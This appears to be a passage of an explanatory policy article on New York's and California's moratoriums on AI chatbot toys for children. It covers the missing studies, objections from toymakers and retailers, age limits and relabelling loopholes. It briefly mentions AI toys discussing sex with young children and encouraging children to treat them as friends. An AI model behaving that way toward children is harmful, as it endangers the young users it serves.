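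In a Common Sense Media poll, more than half of parents did not want AI toys to act as friends or provide emotional comfort, but nearly one in five did.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the New York bill, said in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* that the moratorium would give experts time to study the effects on children. The press release described a task force of several state agencies. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) shows that the first Assembly draft included a section on an interagency study, which later versions left out. Neither New York's final law nor California's requires a study.

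The agencies could still start a study, and universities can research the toys without a law. But without a plan or money for this research, the two legislatures may have little more evidence when the bans expire than when they passed them.

### Objections from toymakers and retailers

The Toy Association, which represents American toymakers, opposes moratoriums, prefers a study and is writing voluntary guidelines for AI toys, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), the association said responsible companies already follow strict rules. It pointed to more than 100 federal safety standards and tests, including the law on children's online privacy, and advised parents to buy from reputable brands.

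This was a weak defence, because the Toy Association's *Statement on AI & Internet Connected Toys / Internet of Things* describes the 100 standards as protecting children's physical safety. A talking bear can pass all of them and still discuss sex with a five-year-old. The new guidelines could be more useful if they include tests of long conversations and the association publishes the results. But they are voluntary, so a brand that makes bad toys can ignore them.

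The objection that the bans will remove useful products is more persuasive. Even Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*, a critical article, accepts that some AI toys might become valuable learning tools. The pediatricians told the committee that California's bill would not prohibit educational technology, but the final text has no exception for educational toys. A friendly robot that helps a seven-year-old practise Spanish and remembers which words were difficult last week could easily count as a companion.

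OpenAI lets 14-year-olds in California use ChatGPT on a phone, but from January the age limit will bar companies from selling them a plush fox that runs the same model if the fox counts as a companion toy. New York's limit of 12 fits the evidence better, because the most worrying tests involved toys for much younger children.

Neither law gives a toymaker a way to prove that its product is safe. Kumma improved greatly between two tests a year apart, but another good result would not let FoloToy sell the bear in California before 2031. This reduces the incentive to make toys safer. Amazon's scheme does let brands return to sale once they are approved, but they will still not be able to sell banned toys to customers in the two states.

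A legislature could combine the two approaches by lifting the ban early for toys that pass a public test that includes hour-long conversations, and repeating the test whenever the model changes. This would not satisfy people who object to artificial friends for small children, whatever the toys say. It would work well for the Spanish-teaching robot, particularly if its maker removed the features that encourage a child to treat it as a friend.

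The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make a shop liable only if it knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final law does not include the word "knowingly". A shopkeeper can see from the box that a toy rabbit talks, but may not be able to tell whether it uses a language model or plays recorded lines. But a rule that punished only knowing sales would give shops a reason not to ask how a toy works. Lawmakers could instead require shops to get a written statement from the supplier and protect shops that reasonably relied on it.

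The Civil Justice Association of California, which also opposed the bill, argued that the definition of a toy was too broad and would cause lawsuits over products that few people think of as toys. The final version partly addressed this objection by limiting the ban to physical products for play and lowering the age, but robots and decorative gadgets that appeal to both teenagers and adults will still cause disputes.

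Sellers may also try to avoid the bans by relabelling toys as products for adults. An "18+" label alone should not be enough in California, because the law covers design and marketing. New York uses the federal definition, which considers the manufacturer's label, advertising and how consumers commonly see the product. But someone has to notice the listing and bring a case, and the seller may be a small company abroad that closes its account and opens another.

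Relabelling a toy as a product for adults could even make it more dangerous. The company would have less reason to include a child setting or strict filters, and a grandparent who likes the picture may still buy it for a three-year-old.
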